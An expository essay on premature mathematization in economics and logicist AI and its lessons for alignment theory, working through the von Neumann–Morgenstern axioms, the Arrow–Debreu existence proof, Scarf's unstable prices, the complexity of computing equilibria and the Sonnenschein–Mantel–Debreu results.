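# Premature mathematization in economics and logicist AI, and what it implies for alignment theory

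## What it means to mathematize a subject too early

A subject is mathematized prematurely when researchers settle on a formal framework before anyone knows which features of the subject the framework must keep. Critics have said this happened in two large research programmes of the twentieth century. In economics, theorists spent decades on general equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market at once. In artificial intelligence, logicists tried to build intelligent machines by writing knowledge as sentences of formal logic and deriving actions from them. Researchers in both programmes proved theorems that still stand, but both programmes lost their central place in their fields. The question of whether formalization is premature now arises for alignment theory, a younger field that seeks mathematical definitions and theorems about AI systems that do what their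 designers intend.

### Formalization and axioms

To formalize a problem is to state it in mathematical or logical terms precise enough to prove theorems about it. The philosopher Patrick Suppes (1968), in *The Desirability of Formalization in Science*, took the standard to be a formulation in set theory, the common language of modern mathematics. Theorists usually reach it by axiomatization. They choose a few primitive concepts to leave undefined, state what existing mathematics the theory may use, and list the axioms, the assumptions about the primitives from which everything else must follow. Suppes (2001), in *Axiomatic Theories*, also asked theorists to explain what counts as a model of the theory (any structure in which the axioms hold) and when two models have the same structure.

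Leaving the primitives undefined has a practical benefit. "Commodity" is a primitive in axiomatic economics. In 1953 the economist Kenneth Arrow let the word cover goods whose delivery depends on how the world turns out, so that an umbrella delivered if it rains became a different commodity from an umbrella delivered if it stays dry. This extended a theory of economies without uncertainty to economies with it, without any change to the mathematics. Gerard Debreu (1991), who helped build general equilibrium theory, gave this as an example of the benefits of abstraction. He also described a test of rigour, which is to remove every economic interpretation and see whether the mathematics stands by itself. He judged that few articles from the late 1930s would pass. A theory that does pass can be separated into mathematical form and economic content, a separation Debreu (1986) had already discussed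 in *Theoretic Models*. A mathematician who knows no economics can check the form but not the content.

Suppes's best case for formalizing is probability. Before Andrei Kolmogorov published axioms for it in 1933, people were confused about elementary matters, such as what kinds of things have probabilities. The axioms won acceptance almost immediately. They raised the level of the argument without ending it, since they also fit interpretations that match nobody's idea of probability. Defenders of economic models make a more modest case. As the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *What's Wrong with Economic Models* puts it, reasoning from a formal model often makes it easier to see how strong an argument's assumptions have to be and how much the conclusion changes when one of them is changed.

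### Idealizations that come off and idealizations that do not

An idealization is an assumption that a modeller knows is false but makes to simplify the model. Standard examples are frictionless planes, fully rational agents and unlimited computing power. Philosophers call these deliberate distortions Galilean, after Galileo, who worked this way.

A puck sliding over frictionless ice at 10 metres per second keeps that speed forever. With a small amount of friction (a coefficient of 0.01), it loses about a tenth of a metre per second every second, so the frictionless answer is nearly right for the first few seconds, and for longer if the friction is smaller. But the same assumption gives the wrong answer about whether the puck ever stops, because any friction at all will eventually stop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the general condition, due to the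 philosopher Ronald Laymon, that conclusions carry over from the ideal case if systems behave more and more like it as their properties approach it. The inference fails when behaviour jumps at the limit, as it does here when friction reaches zero and the puck never stops.

Ernan McMullin, who named Galilean idealization in 1985, thought its simplifying assumptions are justified when scientists can later remove them. His example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which treats the electron as too slow for relativity to matter. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity to the model. The corrected version predicted a splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines that Bohr's had missed, and it reproduced Bohr's results for speeds far below that of light. So Bohr's successes had not depended on the false assumption.

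Several philosophers have since objected that this asks too much, because no scientist has a complete description of an atom or an economy for a model to return to. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, accept the objection and propose that a model need only be compared with a *less* idealized one, over some stated range of conditions. Sommerfeld's version still treated the proton as having no parts, yet it supported Bohr's model. This weaker standard seems the fair one for economics and AI. A theory fails it if its main results disappear when someone makes an assumption somewhat more realistic. A theory can still pass if it contains falsehoods, even ones that nobody can yet remove.

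Some assumptions are in a model only because the proof needs them. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, separate these "tractability assumptions" from substantial assumptions, which describe the mechanism under study, and Galilean assumptions, which remove outside disturbances such as friction. A physicist knows what putting friction back would mean, but it is often unclear what the realistic replacement for a tractability assumption would be. Economists can instead swap one such assumption for another that is unrealistic in a different way, and see whether the result still holds. If it does not, the result is probably an artefact of the mathematics. Economists depend heavily on this kind of check because they have no deeper theory from which to calculate how much an idealization distorts the result, as physicists often do. Critics doubt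 that economists run it often enough on the assumptions that most need it.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2007) makes a similar distinction in *The vanity of rigour in economics*. She argues that blaming an economic model for unrealistic assumptions is often like blaming Galileo for polishing his inclined plane, but that other unrealistic assumptions can be totally misleading, and the nature of contemporary economic theory may make those hard to avoid.

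### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

One piece of mathematics belongs to both economics and alignment theory. John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, and their theorem about choice under risk became the standard account of a rational agent. It concerns lotteries, a technical word for any option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, sets out the axioms, which in words are these:

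- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A for the agent, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity.** If the agent ranks A below B and B below C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

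Stefánsson adds the assumption, which many presentations leave unstated, that the agent cares only about the final probability of each outcome and not about whether one draw or several produced it.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all this behaves as if it had attached a number u, a utility, to every outcome and always chose the lottery with the highest expected utility. For a lottery L that yields outcomes O₁, O₂, …, Oₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ,

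EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ).

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker assigns utility 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry but carrying the umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. A second walker ranks the three outcomes in the same order but assigns them utilities of 8, 4 and 2. Taking the umbrella now has a utility of 4. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so this walker leaves it at home.

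The utilities must therefore represent more than a ranking. The continuity axiom implies that, for each walker, carrying the umbrella is exactly as good as some gamble between the best outcome and the worst. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is one in two for the first walker, because 5 lies halfway between 0 and 10, and one in three for the second, because 4 lies a third of the way from 2 to 8. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, so the first walker carries it and the second leaves it. Only the ranking and these probabilities have meaning, so multiplying all of a walker's utilities by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, changes none of the walker's choices.

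Results of this type, called representation theorems, show that choices obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing something. Stefánsson stresses that utility here is only a numerical description of preferences and need not correspond to anything the agent recognises.

The axioms are not equally secure. Many people feel that no odds would justify risking death for £10, which would violate continuity, though most of them would cross a road to pick up a £10 note. Completeness faces a more serious objection. The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that it was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, and hard to accept even as an ideal, because it requires a preference even in hypothetical choices that nobody will ever face. Dropping completeness is also a bigger change than adding friction back into a physical model. Any two numbers are comparable, so no single utility function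 can represent the preferences of an agent that finds two options incomparable. Mathematics is still possible without the axiom, but the theorem no longer holds in this form.

### Alignment theory and its precedents

AI alignment is the technical project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. Alignment theory is its mathematical branch. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find that the field's dominant practice took its view of both people and machines from rational choice theory. It treats people as approximately maximizing a utility function, and expected utility maximization as the standard for designing and analysing machines. The *VNM Theorem* reference page on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss alignment theory, lists the same four axioms as above. Alignment theorists also have their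 own reason to expect capable machines to fit the theorem. According to the coherence arguments, an agent that violates the axioms accepts avoidable losses.

Alignment theory inherited its model of an agent from economics, which has used it for about eighty years. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that disputes in alignment echo long-standing objections to that model, and complain that the field has yet to absorb them. Early AI is a different kind of precedent, in which the same engineering discipline tried to capture intelligence in a formal language chosen in advance. It ran into the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged, or of inferring it with little computation. Defenders of alignment theory can find mathematics in both histories that outlived its first purpose, while critics can find decades of work on the wrong question.

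### Three different charges

Complaints about premature mathematics often run together three accusations that need quite different evidence.

A theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, this conclusion follows", so only a mistake in the proof can refute it. Showing that real people violate the completeness assumption does not refute the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Itzhak Gilboa and three co-authors go further, in a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why economics is case-based*, and hold that an economic model cannot be wrong so long as its mathematics is correct. Their position answers the simplest charge against premature mathematization, that the theorems are false, but it concedes a good deal to the next charge.

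A critic may accept every proof and still object that the theorems describe nothing real. Ingrao (2018) describes the models of current economics as formalizations of fictional worlds, with loose and controversial criteria for connecting them to economic events. The useful concept here is empirical content, meaning the observations that a theory rules out. A forecast that it will either rain or not rain has none. Cartwright, in *Economics as a Science*, quotes Karl Popper on this point. Popper noticed that admirers of Marx, Freud and Adler were impressed by how much those theories could explain, but he held that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could refute. Expected utility theory does have content, provided the observer settles beforehand what counts as an outcome. For example, its independence axiom rules out preferring tea to coffee while also preferring a coin toss between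 coffee and water to a coin toss between tea and water. Whether a larger theory built from such agents has content is a separate question, which a theorem can sometimes settle.

The last accusation is that the framework crowds out better work, which can hold even if the theorems are true and apply to something. Robert Northcott (2021) states it most exactly in *Economic theory and empirical science*. He asks whether the mix of theory and other methods produces empirical success as efficiently as some other mix would, taking into account the fieldwork that nobody did and the methods that nobody taught. He does not object to idealization itself, since physics idealizes just as freely. His main example is the American government's auctions of radio spectrum from 1994 to 1996, which raised $20 billion and which the press hailed as a triumph of game theory. No model yielded the design, whose rules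 ran to over 130 pages. Theory suggested initial ideas, but much of the rest came from laboratory trials, which revealed price bubbles that the models had not predicted. Earlier sales in New Zealand and Australia went badly, with one New Zealand student winning a television licence with a bid of $5, even though much the same theory was available.

The case is good evidence that theory was not enough, but weaker evidence that economists did too much of it. That depends on what they would have found out otherwise, and Northcott admits that such estimates are rough. Theory would be more likely to crowd out other research if the profession made it a condition of admission. Cartwright (2025), in *Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?*, quotes an account of such a rule, under which economists must derive behaviour from strict maximization and may not argue by example.

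### "Premature" without hindsight

"Premature" has to refer to something that people could have noticed at the time. If it meant only that a framework later disappointed, every abandoned theory would be premature, and calling a theory premature would explain nothing.

The economist Richard Nelson offers one possible test of whether a subject was mathematized too early, in a passage that Rufus Pollock's *Formalization in Economics* reproduces. Nelson wants "appreciative theory", an informal causal account that stays close to the phenomena, to be reasonably well worked out before anyone builds formal theory. Without it, little constrains the modelling. The test is whether, when a formalism was adopted, people in the field could say, on evidence, what a good one had to reproduce. Probability in 1933 seems to pass. Mathematicians were confused about its foundations, but they knew enough about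 how probabilities behave to recognise the right axioms.

Suppes would resist any rule that delays mathematizing a subject. He compares starting a theory without stating all its assumptions to building a house whose foundation keeps changing while the upper storeys go up. Nelson partly agrees, because formalizing an informal story exposes its gaps well before the model is finished. Ecologists' early predator-prey equations described no actual population accurately, but they gave later, more realistic models a starting point.

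An early formalism becomes premature, and does damage, when theorists fix it so that evidence about what matters can no longer change it. Northcott observes that theory in modern physics has mostly developed in step with empirical feedback, and that string theory is controversial because it is an exception. A historian can look for that feedback without knowing whether the theory eventually succeeded, by examining how theorists responded when a result or an observation went against the framework. They may have changed the primitives, or kept them and looked for weaker assumptions under which the old theorems would still hold.

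## The general equilibrium model and what its existence proof shows

General equilibrium theory is an attempt to explain every price in an economy at once. If a frost ruins coffee plants, the price of coffee rises. Some drinkers switch to tea, tea growers earn more and spend it, and the change spreads to unrelated markets. Léon Walras, who founded the theory between 1874 and 1877, described such an economy with a system of equations but could not show that the equations had a solution. Arrow and Debreu proved in 1954 that they do, under stated assumptions.

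### The model and a two-person economy

The model begins with a list of goods. Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, made the list finite and treated the same item at a different place or date as a different good, so bread today and bread next year have separate prices. Each consumer starts with an endowment, the goods they already own, and has preferences over bundles of goods. A utility function represents these preferences, but since the consumer faces no gambles, only its ranking of bundles matters. Everyone takes prices as given. A consumer's income is what the endowment would sell for, plus a share of firms' profits if the economy has firms. The consumer buys the best bundle this income can pay for, which determines their demand for each good at every set of prices.

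Aggregate excess demand is the sum of these demands minus the supply. Prices are in equilibrium when excess demand is zero in every market, except that some of a good may be left over if its price is zero.

Suppose A owns one unit of good x and spends half of any income on x and half on y. (Someone whose utility is the square root of xy would do this.) B owns one unit of y and spends a quarter of any income on x and the rest on y. Let y cost 1 and x cost p.

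| | Income | Demand for x | Demand for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | p | 1/2 | p/2 |
| B | 1 | 1/(4p) | 3/4 |

One unit of each good exists, so the excess demands are

z_x = 1/2 + 1/(4p) − 1 = 1/(4p) − 1/2

z_y = p/2 + 3/4 − 1 = p/2 − 1/4.

Both are zero when p is 0.5. At that price A ends up with half a unit of x and a quarter of a unit of y, and B has the rest.

Setting the price of y at 1 loses no generality. If both prices doubled, both incomes would double too, and each person could afford the same bundles. Excess demand therefore depends only on relative prices.

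The same price clears both markets because A and B each spend their whole income, so the value of what they want to buy always equals the value of what they own. Hence p·z_x + z_y = 0 at every price, which is Walras's law. At a price of 1, for example, supply of x exceeds demand by a quarter of a unit, and demand for y exceeds supply by the same amount. In an economy with many goods, the law implies that if all markets but one clear, the last one also clears, provided its good has a positive price.

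### How the existence proof works

With n goods, there are n − 1 relative prices to find and, by Walras's law, n − 1 independent equations. Walras and his successors relied on this match to argue that an equilibrium exists. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, Debreu (1983) objected that such a count cannot convince a mathematician. For example, x² = −1 is one equation in one unknown, but no real number solves it.

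In the two-person economy, excess demand for x is positive when p is very low, negative when p is high, and continuous in between, so it must be zero at some price. This argument doesn't work with many goods, because a price change that clears one market disturbs the others, so Arrow and Debreu needed a fixed-point theorem. The simplest such theorem, Brouwer's, guarantees that any continuous rule sending each point of a disc to a point of the same disc leaves at least one point where it was. Shizuo Kakutani extended this in 1941 to rules that send each point to a convex set of points (a set that contains the straight line between any two of its members). Economists need the extension because a firm or consumer may have several equally good choices.

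Arrow and Debreu applied Kakutani's theorem by turning the economy into a game. Consumers choose bundles, firms choose production plans, and a fictitious player chooses prices that add up to 1. The price-setter's payoff is the total value of excess demand at those prices, so this player gains by raising the prices of scarce goods and lowering the others. A rule assigns to each combination of choices every player's best replies to the others' choices. A fixed point of this rule is a combination in which every choice is a best reply, and Kakutani's theorem implies that one exists.

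It remains to show that this point is an equilibrium of the economy. By Walras's law, the price-setter's payoff there is zero. If any good were in excess demand, the price-setter could earn more than zero by putting the entire price on that good, so the prices would not be a best reply. Therefore no good is in excess demand. Any good in excess supply must have a price of zero, since otherwise the total value of excess demand would be negative.

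Düppe (2012), in *Arrow and Debreu De-Homogenized*, traces the argument's extra player to Arrow, who had read John Nash's work on games, and its use of the fixed-point theorem to Debreu, who had little interest in games and approached the theorem as topology. Lionel McKenzie, working separately, also used Kakutani's theorem in 1954 to prove that an equilibrium exists in a model of world trade.

### What the theorem assumes

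Kakutani's theorem requires convexity, which restricts the economies the existence proof covers. Firms cannot have increasing returns. If a firm takes prices as given and its unit costs keep falling as it grows, then once it is profitable it has no best plan, because a larger one is always more profitable. Consumers who prefer one bundle to another must also prefer any blend of the two to the worse one. The proof also assumes that, whatever bundle a consumer has, there is another they would prefer.

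In the first version of the theorem, each consumer must own more of every good than they need, which Arrow and Debreu themselves called "clearly unrealistic". Their second version requires only that everyone can supply some kind of labour that is always productive. They also explained why an equilibrium may not exist without this condition. Suppose each worker needs a machine and machines are scarce. At any positive wage, more people may want work than there are machines, and at a zero wage nobody works although firms would like to hire, so no wage clears the market. Border, in *(Non)-Existence of Walrasian Equilibrium*, collects examples of economies that each violate one assumption and have no equilibrium, though he adds that this does not make every assumption necessary.

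Later theorists removed several of these conditions. *The Classical Theorem on Existence of Competitive Equilibrium* (McKenzie, 1981) proves existence without assuming that consumers can survive without trade, or even that their preferences are transitive. The theorem therefore holds under somewhat more realistic assumptions, but it still does not cover increasing returns.

Arrow and Debreu argued that the competitive model can be a reasonably accurate description of reality only if its equations are consistent with each other. Their proof shows that the equations are consistent, but it gives no reason to think that an actual economy is at or near equilibrium.

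### The two welfare theorems

Existence also mattered because of two theorems relating equilibrium to Pareto optimality. Arrow and Debreu had each proved both in general form by 1950. An allocation of goods is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

Under the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. An account of Arrow's work from the Econometric Society gives the proof in a few lines, which the two-person economy can illustrate. At equilibrium, A's income is 0.5 and B's is 1. If another allocation made A better off and B no worse off, A's new bundle would have to cost more than 0.5, or A would have bought it already. B's would have to cost at least 1, because otherwise B could have used the money left over to buy something better. The new allocation would therefore cost more than 1.5, but all the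 goods in the economy are worth exactly 1.5, so the economy can't supply it. The proof doesn't require convexity, but it does require that people always want more of something, take prices as given and care only about their own consumption, and that everything they care about has a market. The last two conditions fail when, for example, factory smoke drifts over a neighbour's garden.

The second theorem is the converse of the first and, unlike the first, requires convexity. Any Pareto-optimal allocation can be an equilibrium if someone first redistributes the endowments suitably. If A and B each started with half a unit of both goods, the price of x would be 0.6 and A would end up with two thirds of the x and two fifths of the y. A does better than before and B does worse, but both outcomes are Pareto-optimal. The theorems give no basis for choosing between them, and even an allocation that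 gives everything to one person is Pareto-optimal.

### Uniqueness

Arrow and Debreu wrote that they investigated neither the uniqueness of equilibrium nor its stability. Both turned out to be much harder than existence.

An economy can have many equilibria. Suppose A owns one unit of left shoes, B owns one unit of right shoes, and each wants only complete pairs. Then any positive prices clear both markets, so the model doesn't determine how the pairs are divided, and either A or B could get nearly all of them. This result requires the two stocks to be exactly equal. If there were slightly more right shoes than left, right shoes would be free and B would get no pairs.

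Debreu recalled in his Nobel lecture that, by the late 1960s, the known conditions for a single equilibrium were so strong that theorists had given up on uniqueness as a general property. In 1970 he proved instead that, under certain smoothness conditions, all but a negligible set of economies have equilibria that are isolated from one another and shift only a little when endowments change a little. The model can therefore be used to study small changes around a given equilibrium, but it does not determine which equilibrium an economy will be in. The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu (SMD) results of 1972 to 1974 explained why uniqueness required such strong conditions, by showing that individual rationality puts almost no restriction on aggregate excess demand.

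### Scarf's cycling prices

Walras had suggested informally that markets reach equilibrium by trial and error, with prices rising where demand exceeds supply and falling where supply exceeds demand. This works in the two-person economy. When p is above 0.5, the supply of x exceeds demand, so p falls, and when p is below 0.5, it rises. Theorists had proved that the process works for any economy with two goods, and for any number of goods that are gross substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one raises the demand for all the others.

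Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, found an economy where it fails. It has three consumers and three goods. The first owns a unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, the second owns good 2 and wants 2 and 3, and the third owns good 3 and wants 3 and 1. The first consumer has income p₁ and buys p₁/(p₁ + p₂) of each good. Working out the others in the same way gives an excess demand for good 1 of

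z₁ = p₃/(p₃ + p₁) − p₂/(p₁ + p₂),

with matching formulas for goods 2 and 3. The only equilibrium has all three prices equal.

If each price changes at a rate equal to its good's excess demand, Walras's law implies that the sum of the squared prices stays constant. Scarf showed that in this economy the product of the three prices stays constant too. If prices start at 1.4, 1 and 0.2, their squares add up to 3, so the only equilibrium they could reach is 1, 1 and 1, where the product is 1. But their product stays at 0.28, so they circle the equilibrium forever.

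These consumers have extreme tastes, but Scarf then constructed smoother examples and concluded that instability is "a relatively common phenomenon". He was less sure what it meant. Real prices might behave like this, the rule for changing prices might be wrong because the model leaves out saving and interest, or real people's tastes might not clash in this way.

Later work gives some support to the first two of these readings. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports a laboratory market in which people traded in an ordinary double auction, without waiting for prices to settle. Average prices still orbited the equilibrium in the predicted direction when Scarf's model predicted orbits, and converged when it predicted convergence. The experimenters had assigned the tastes, though, so the result cannot show how common such tastes are. Kumar and Shubik (2004), in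 *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, found that the same equilibrium can be unstable under one rule of price adjustment and stable under another. Stability thus depends on how prices change over time, which the definition of equilibrium leaves out.

### How hard an equilibrium is to compute

A fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists but doesn't give a quick way to find it. Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1962 that the existence of general equilibrium is equivalent to the fixed-point theorems, so there was no easier proof to find. Scarf developed algorithms that compute approximate equilibria. Economists have used them widely, but they aren't guaranteed to be fast.

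Computer scientists measure the difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD, whose standard problem is End-of-the-Line. In this problem, there are a huge number of rooms, each with at most one entrance and one exit, and a short program computes which rooms a given room connects to. You start in a room with an exit but no entrance and must find another room that lacks one of the two. Such a room must exist because the path from the first room cannot loop back on itself, so it has to end somewhere. But n-bit labels allow up to 2ⁿ rooms, and no known method is always much faster than following the path room by room.

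Chen, Dai and colleagues (2009), in *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities*, proved that computing a market equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. This holds even when consumers have simple preferences, where total utility is the sum of the utilities from each good and the value of an additional unit stays constant or falls in steps. *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Markets under Leontief and PLC Utilities* (2014) reports that fast algorithms exist when utility is linear, but that computing an equilibrium is at least as hard as any problem in PPAD when consumers want goods in fixed proportions, as Scarf's consumers do.

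These theorems establish only how hard problems are relative to each other. Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard in absolute terms, and such a proof would also show that P differs from NP. That question was still open in December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two complexity theorists.

Some finer results about equilibrium need a separate check, because many hardness results assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes time at least 2^(cn) for n variables and some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm from OpenAI that solves 3-SAT in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n). PPAD-completeness never relied on the hypothesis,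 so it is unaffected.

These bounds concern approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games, not markets. The best known algorithm takes time n^O(log n) for a game with n strategies per player. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that this is close to optimal, but it assumes a different hypothesis, that End-of-the-Line takes roughly exponential time. In the form given in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the bound fails only if End-of-the-Line can be solved in time 2^O(n^(1−δ)) for some δ above zero. The new 3-SAT algorithm is much slower than that, so an equally fast algorithm for End-of-the-Line would not undermine the bound. A related bound, on finding the approximate equilibrium with the highest total payoff, did assume the original hypothesis, so it has lost its support, though it may still be true. Szeider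 calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the 3-SAT algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory, so nothing has changed in practice.

For economics, the main worry comes from PPAD-completeness. *Non-Separable, Quasiconcave Utilities are Easy* (2010) calls the market results a serious blow to the hope of confirming the "invisible hand" algorithmically. A computer could imitate a market's steps, so if no computer can find an equilibrium quickly, it is hard to see how a market could. But PPAD-completeness concerns the worst cases, which weakens this argument, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) warns that market problems need not be hard in practice. Real economies may be among the easy cases, but a defender of the model would have to explain what makes them easy, and the assumptions of the existence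 theorem don't provide that explanation.

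## How little individual rationality implies about markets

If aggregate excess demand for a good always fell when its price rose, as in the usual supply-and-demand diagram, an economy with two goods would have one equilibrium and prices would move towards it. Theorists hoped that the rationality of individual consumers would guarantee a similar result for any number of goods. Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that individual rationality places almost no restrictions on aggregate excess demand.

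### What the theorems state

Aggregate excess demand always changes continuously with prices, depends only on relative prices and satisfies Walras's law. The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu (SMD) results show that it need not have any other property when prices are bounded away from zero.

Chiappori and Ekeland give a modern version in *Individual Excess Demands*. Take n goods and a closed, bounded set of strictly positive prices, such as all those that add up to 1 with none below 0.001. Let Z be any twice-differentiable function that depends only on relative prices and satisfies Walras's law. Then any number of utility maximizers, as long as there are at least n, can have excess demands that add up to Z at every price in the set. The theorem leaves out prices near zero, where excess demand can't be arbitrary because people who always want more of a good will ask for huge amounts of it when it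 is almost free.

The original versions differ in strength. Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, showed that any polynomial can be the excess demand for one good over some range of relative prices. In 1973 he asked whether continuity and Walras's law were the only restrictions on the excess demands for all goods together. Mantel (1974) answered yes for differentiable functions, using twice as many consumers as goods. Debreu (1974) needed only continuity and one consumer per good.

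A short argument shows why this works with two goods. Let y cost 1 and x cost p, and draw any continuous curve for the excess demand for x between p = 0.1 and p = 10. A single consumer could not produce most such curves. Someone who buys x at one price will not sell it at a lower one, because they could have made the same purchase for less at the lower price and the same sale for more at the higher one. One consumer's curve can therefore cross from positive to negative as p rises, but never back.

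Two consumers can produce any curve. Suppose A owns plenty of y and buys x at every price in the range, while B owns plenty of x and always sells some. When x gets cheaper, A could repeat any earlier purchase and have money left over. Consistency requires only that A is better off at lower prices, and doesn't limit how much x A buys. The same is true of B at higher prices. So let B sell 10 units at every price, and let A buy 10 units plus the curve's value at that price (if the curve goes below −10, both can trade more). Chiappori and Ekeland's proof for n goods extends this idea. How a consumer ranks different sets of prices fixes the direction of their trade at each one but not its size, and the trades of n consumers with suitably different directions can add up to any Z.

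### Why income effects do not cancel

The economic cause is that a price change redistributes income. When the price of x rises, people who sell x become richer and people who buy it become poorer. Let tᵢ be the amount of x that consumer i buys, which is negative for a seller, and let mᵢ be the extra x they would buy if their income rose by 1. For a small rise in the price of x,

change in excess demand per unit of price = S − (m₁t₁ + m₂t₂ + …).

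S is the total substitution effect, the change that would occur if everyone received just enough compensation to afford their old bundle. Rationality ensures that S is never positive, but it does not determine the sign of the rest, which is the income effect.

At an equilibrium, purchases and sales of x balance, so the tᵢ sum to zero. If everyone had the same m, the income effects would cancel. But suppose a seller with an m of 0.8 sells one unit to a buyer with an m of 0.1. The income effect is then 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so a higher price will raise excess demand if S is above −0.7.

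Theorists looked for assumptions about consumers that would remove the problem. Mantel showed in 1976 that it remains when preferences are homothetic, meaning that each person divides their spending in the same proportions whatever their income. Those proportions, and therefore m, can still differ between people. Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that the problem also remains when everyone has identical preferences and incomes stay in fixed proportion to each other, because rich and poor may still spend an extra pound differently. The economist S. Abu Turab Rizvi noted that preferences that are both identical and homothetic do make the economy behave like a single individual, but called this "an extremely special situation" (quoted in Vienneau 2013).

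### An economy with three equilibria

*Microeconomic Theory* (1995), a standard graduate textbook by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green, has an example with two consumers and two goods. Their utilities are

u_A = x₁ − (1/8)x₂⁻⁸ and u_B = x₂ − (1/8)x₁⁻⁸.

A owns 2 units of good 1 and r units of good 2, and B owns r units of good 1 and 2 units of good 2, where r = 2^(8/9) − 2^(1/9), or about 0.77. Let good 2 cost 1 and good 1 cost p. A's best choice is p^(1/9) units of good 2, with everything else spent on good 1. B's is p^(−1/9) units of good 1, with the rest spent on good 2. The excess demand for good 1 is therefore

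z₁ = r/p − r + p^(−1/9) − p^(−8/9),

which is zero when p is 1/2, 1 or 2.

| Price of good 1 | Good 1 that A sells to B | Good 2 that A gets in return |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

A wants roughly one unit of good 2 at all of these prices. When good 1 becomes cheaper, A has to sell more of it to pay for that unit, while B wants to buy more of it, and the two amounts are equal at three prices. In the formula above, m is 1/p for A, who spends any extra income entirely on good 1, and 0 for B. This difference is why the income effect is so strong. All three outcomes are Pareto-optimal, but A does best when p is 2 and B does best when p is 1/2.

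### Uniqueness, stability and comparative statics

Egbert Dierker showed that the number of equilibria is almost always odd, as Geanakoplos mentions in *Kenneth Arrow’s Contributions to General Equilibrium*. Since theorists can draw excess demand as they like, the number can also be arbitrarily large. The textbook example is rather delicate, though. Between prices of 1 and 2, excess demand never exceeds 0.0014 units, and if r were 7/9 or more, only the equilibrium at 1 would remain. The SMD results establish that economies with several equilibria exist, but not how common they are.

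Walras's trial-and-error process would never settle on the middle equilibrium of the example. From a price slightly above 1, excess demand pushes the price up to 2, and from slightly below 1 it falls to 1/2. With more goods, prices need not settle anywhere, because they move with excess demand, which can be almost any function. Scarf's circling prices are one case among many. Nadal (2019), in *Crítica de la teoría económica neoclásica*, points out that the stability proofs of the late 1950s had to add the assumption either that all goods were gross substitutes or that the market as a whole satisfied the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under that axiom, if one bundle is chosen when another is affordable, the other is never chosen when the first is affordable. Nadal calls the second assumption logically inconsistent because the axiom does not hold for markets. That is too strong, because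 the axiom does hold in special cases, such as when consumers have identical homothetic preferences, though rational consumers do not guarantee it.

Comparative statics, the study of how an equilibrium changes when something else does, also becomes less reliable. If B receives slightly more of good 1, B spends the whole gain on good 2, so the excess demand for good 1 falls by the same amount at every price. The price of good 1 then falls at the two outer equilibria, as one would expect when a good becomes more plentiful, but rises at the middle one. The outer equilibria are also very sensitive. Lowering r by less than 3 per cent, to 0.75, moves the highest equilibrium price from 2 to about 4.5. Debreu's 1970 theorem, that equilibria normally shift only a little when endowments change a little, still applies, but the change in endowments may have to be very small.

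For decades, economists had asked a similar question about individuals, namely which demand functions a rational consumer could have. *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (Hands 2012) argues that the SMD theorems followed naturally from that work, but that the profession considered the individual results a success and received the aggregate ones quite negatively. Individual rationality places definite restrictions on a person's demand, but most of them disappear when individual demands are added together.

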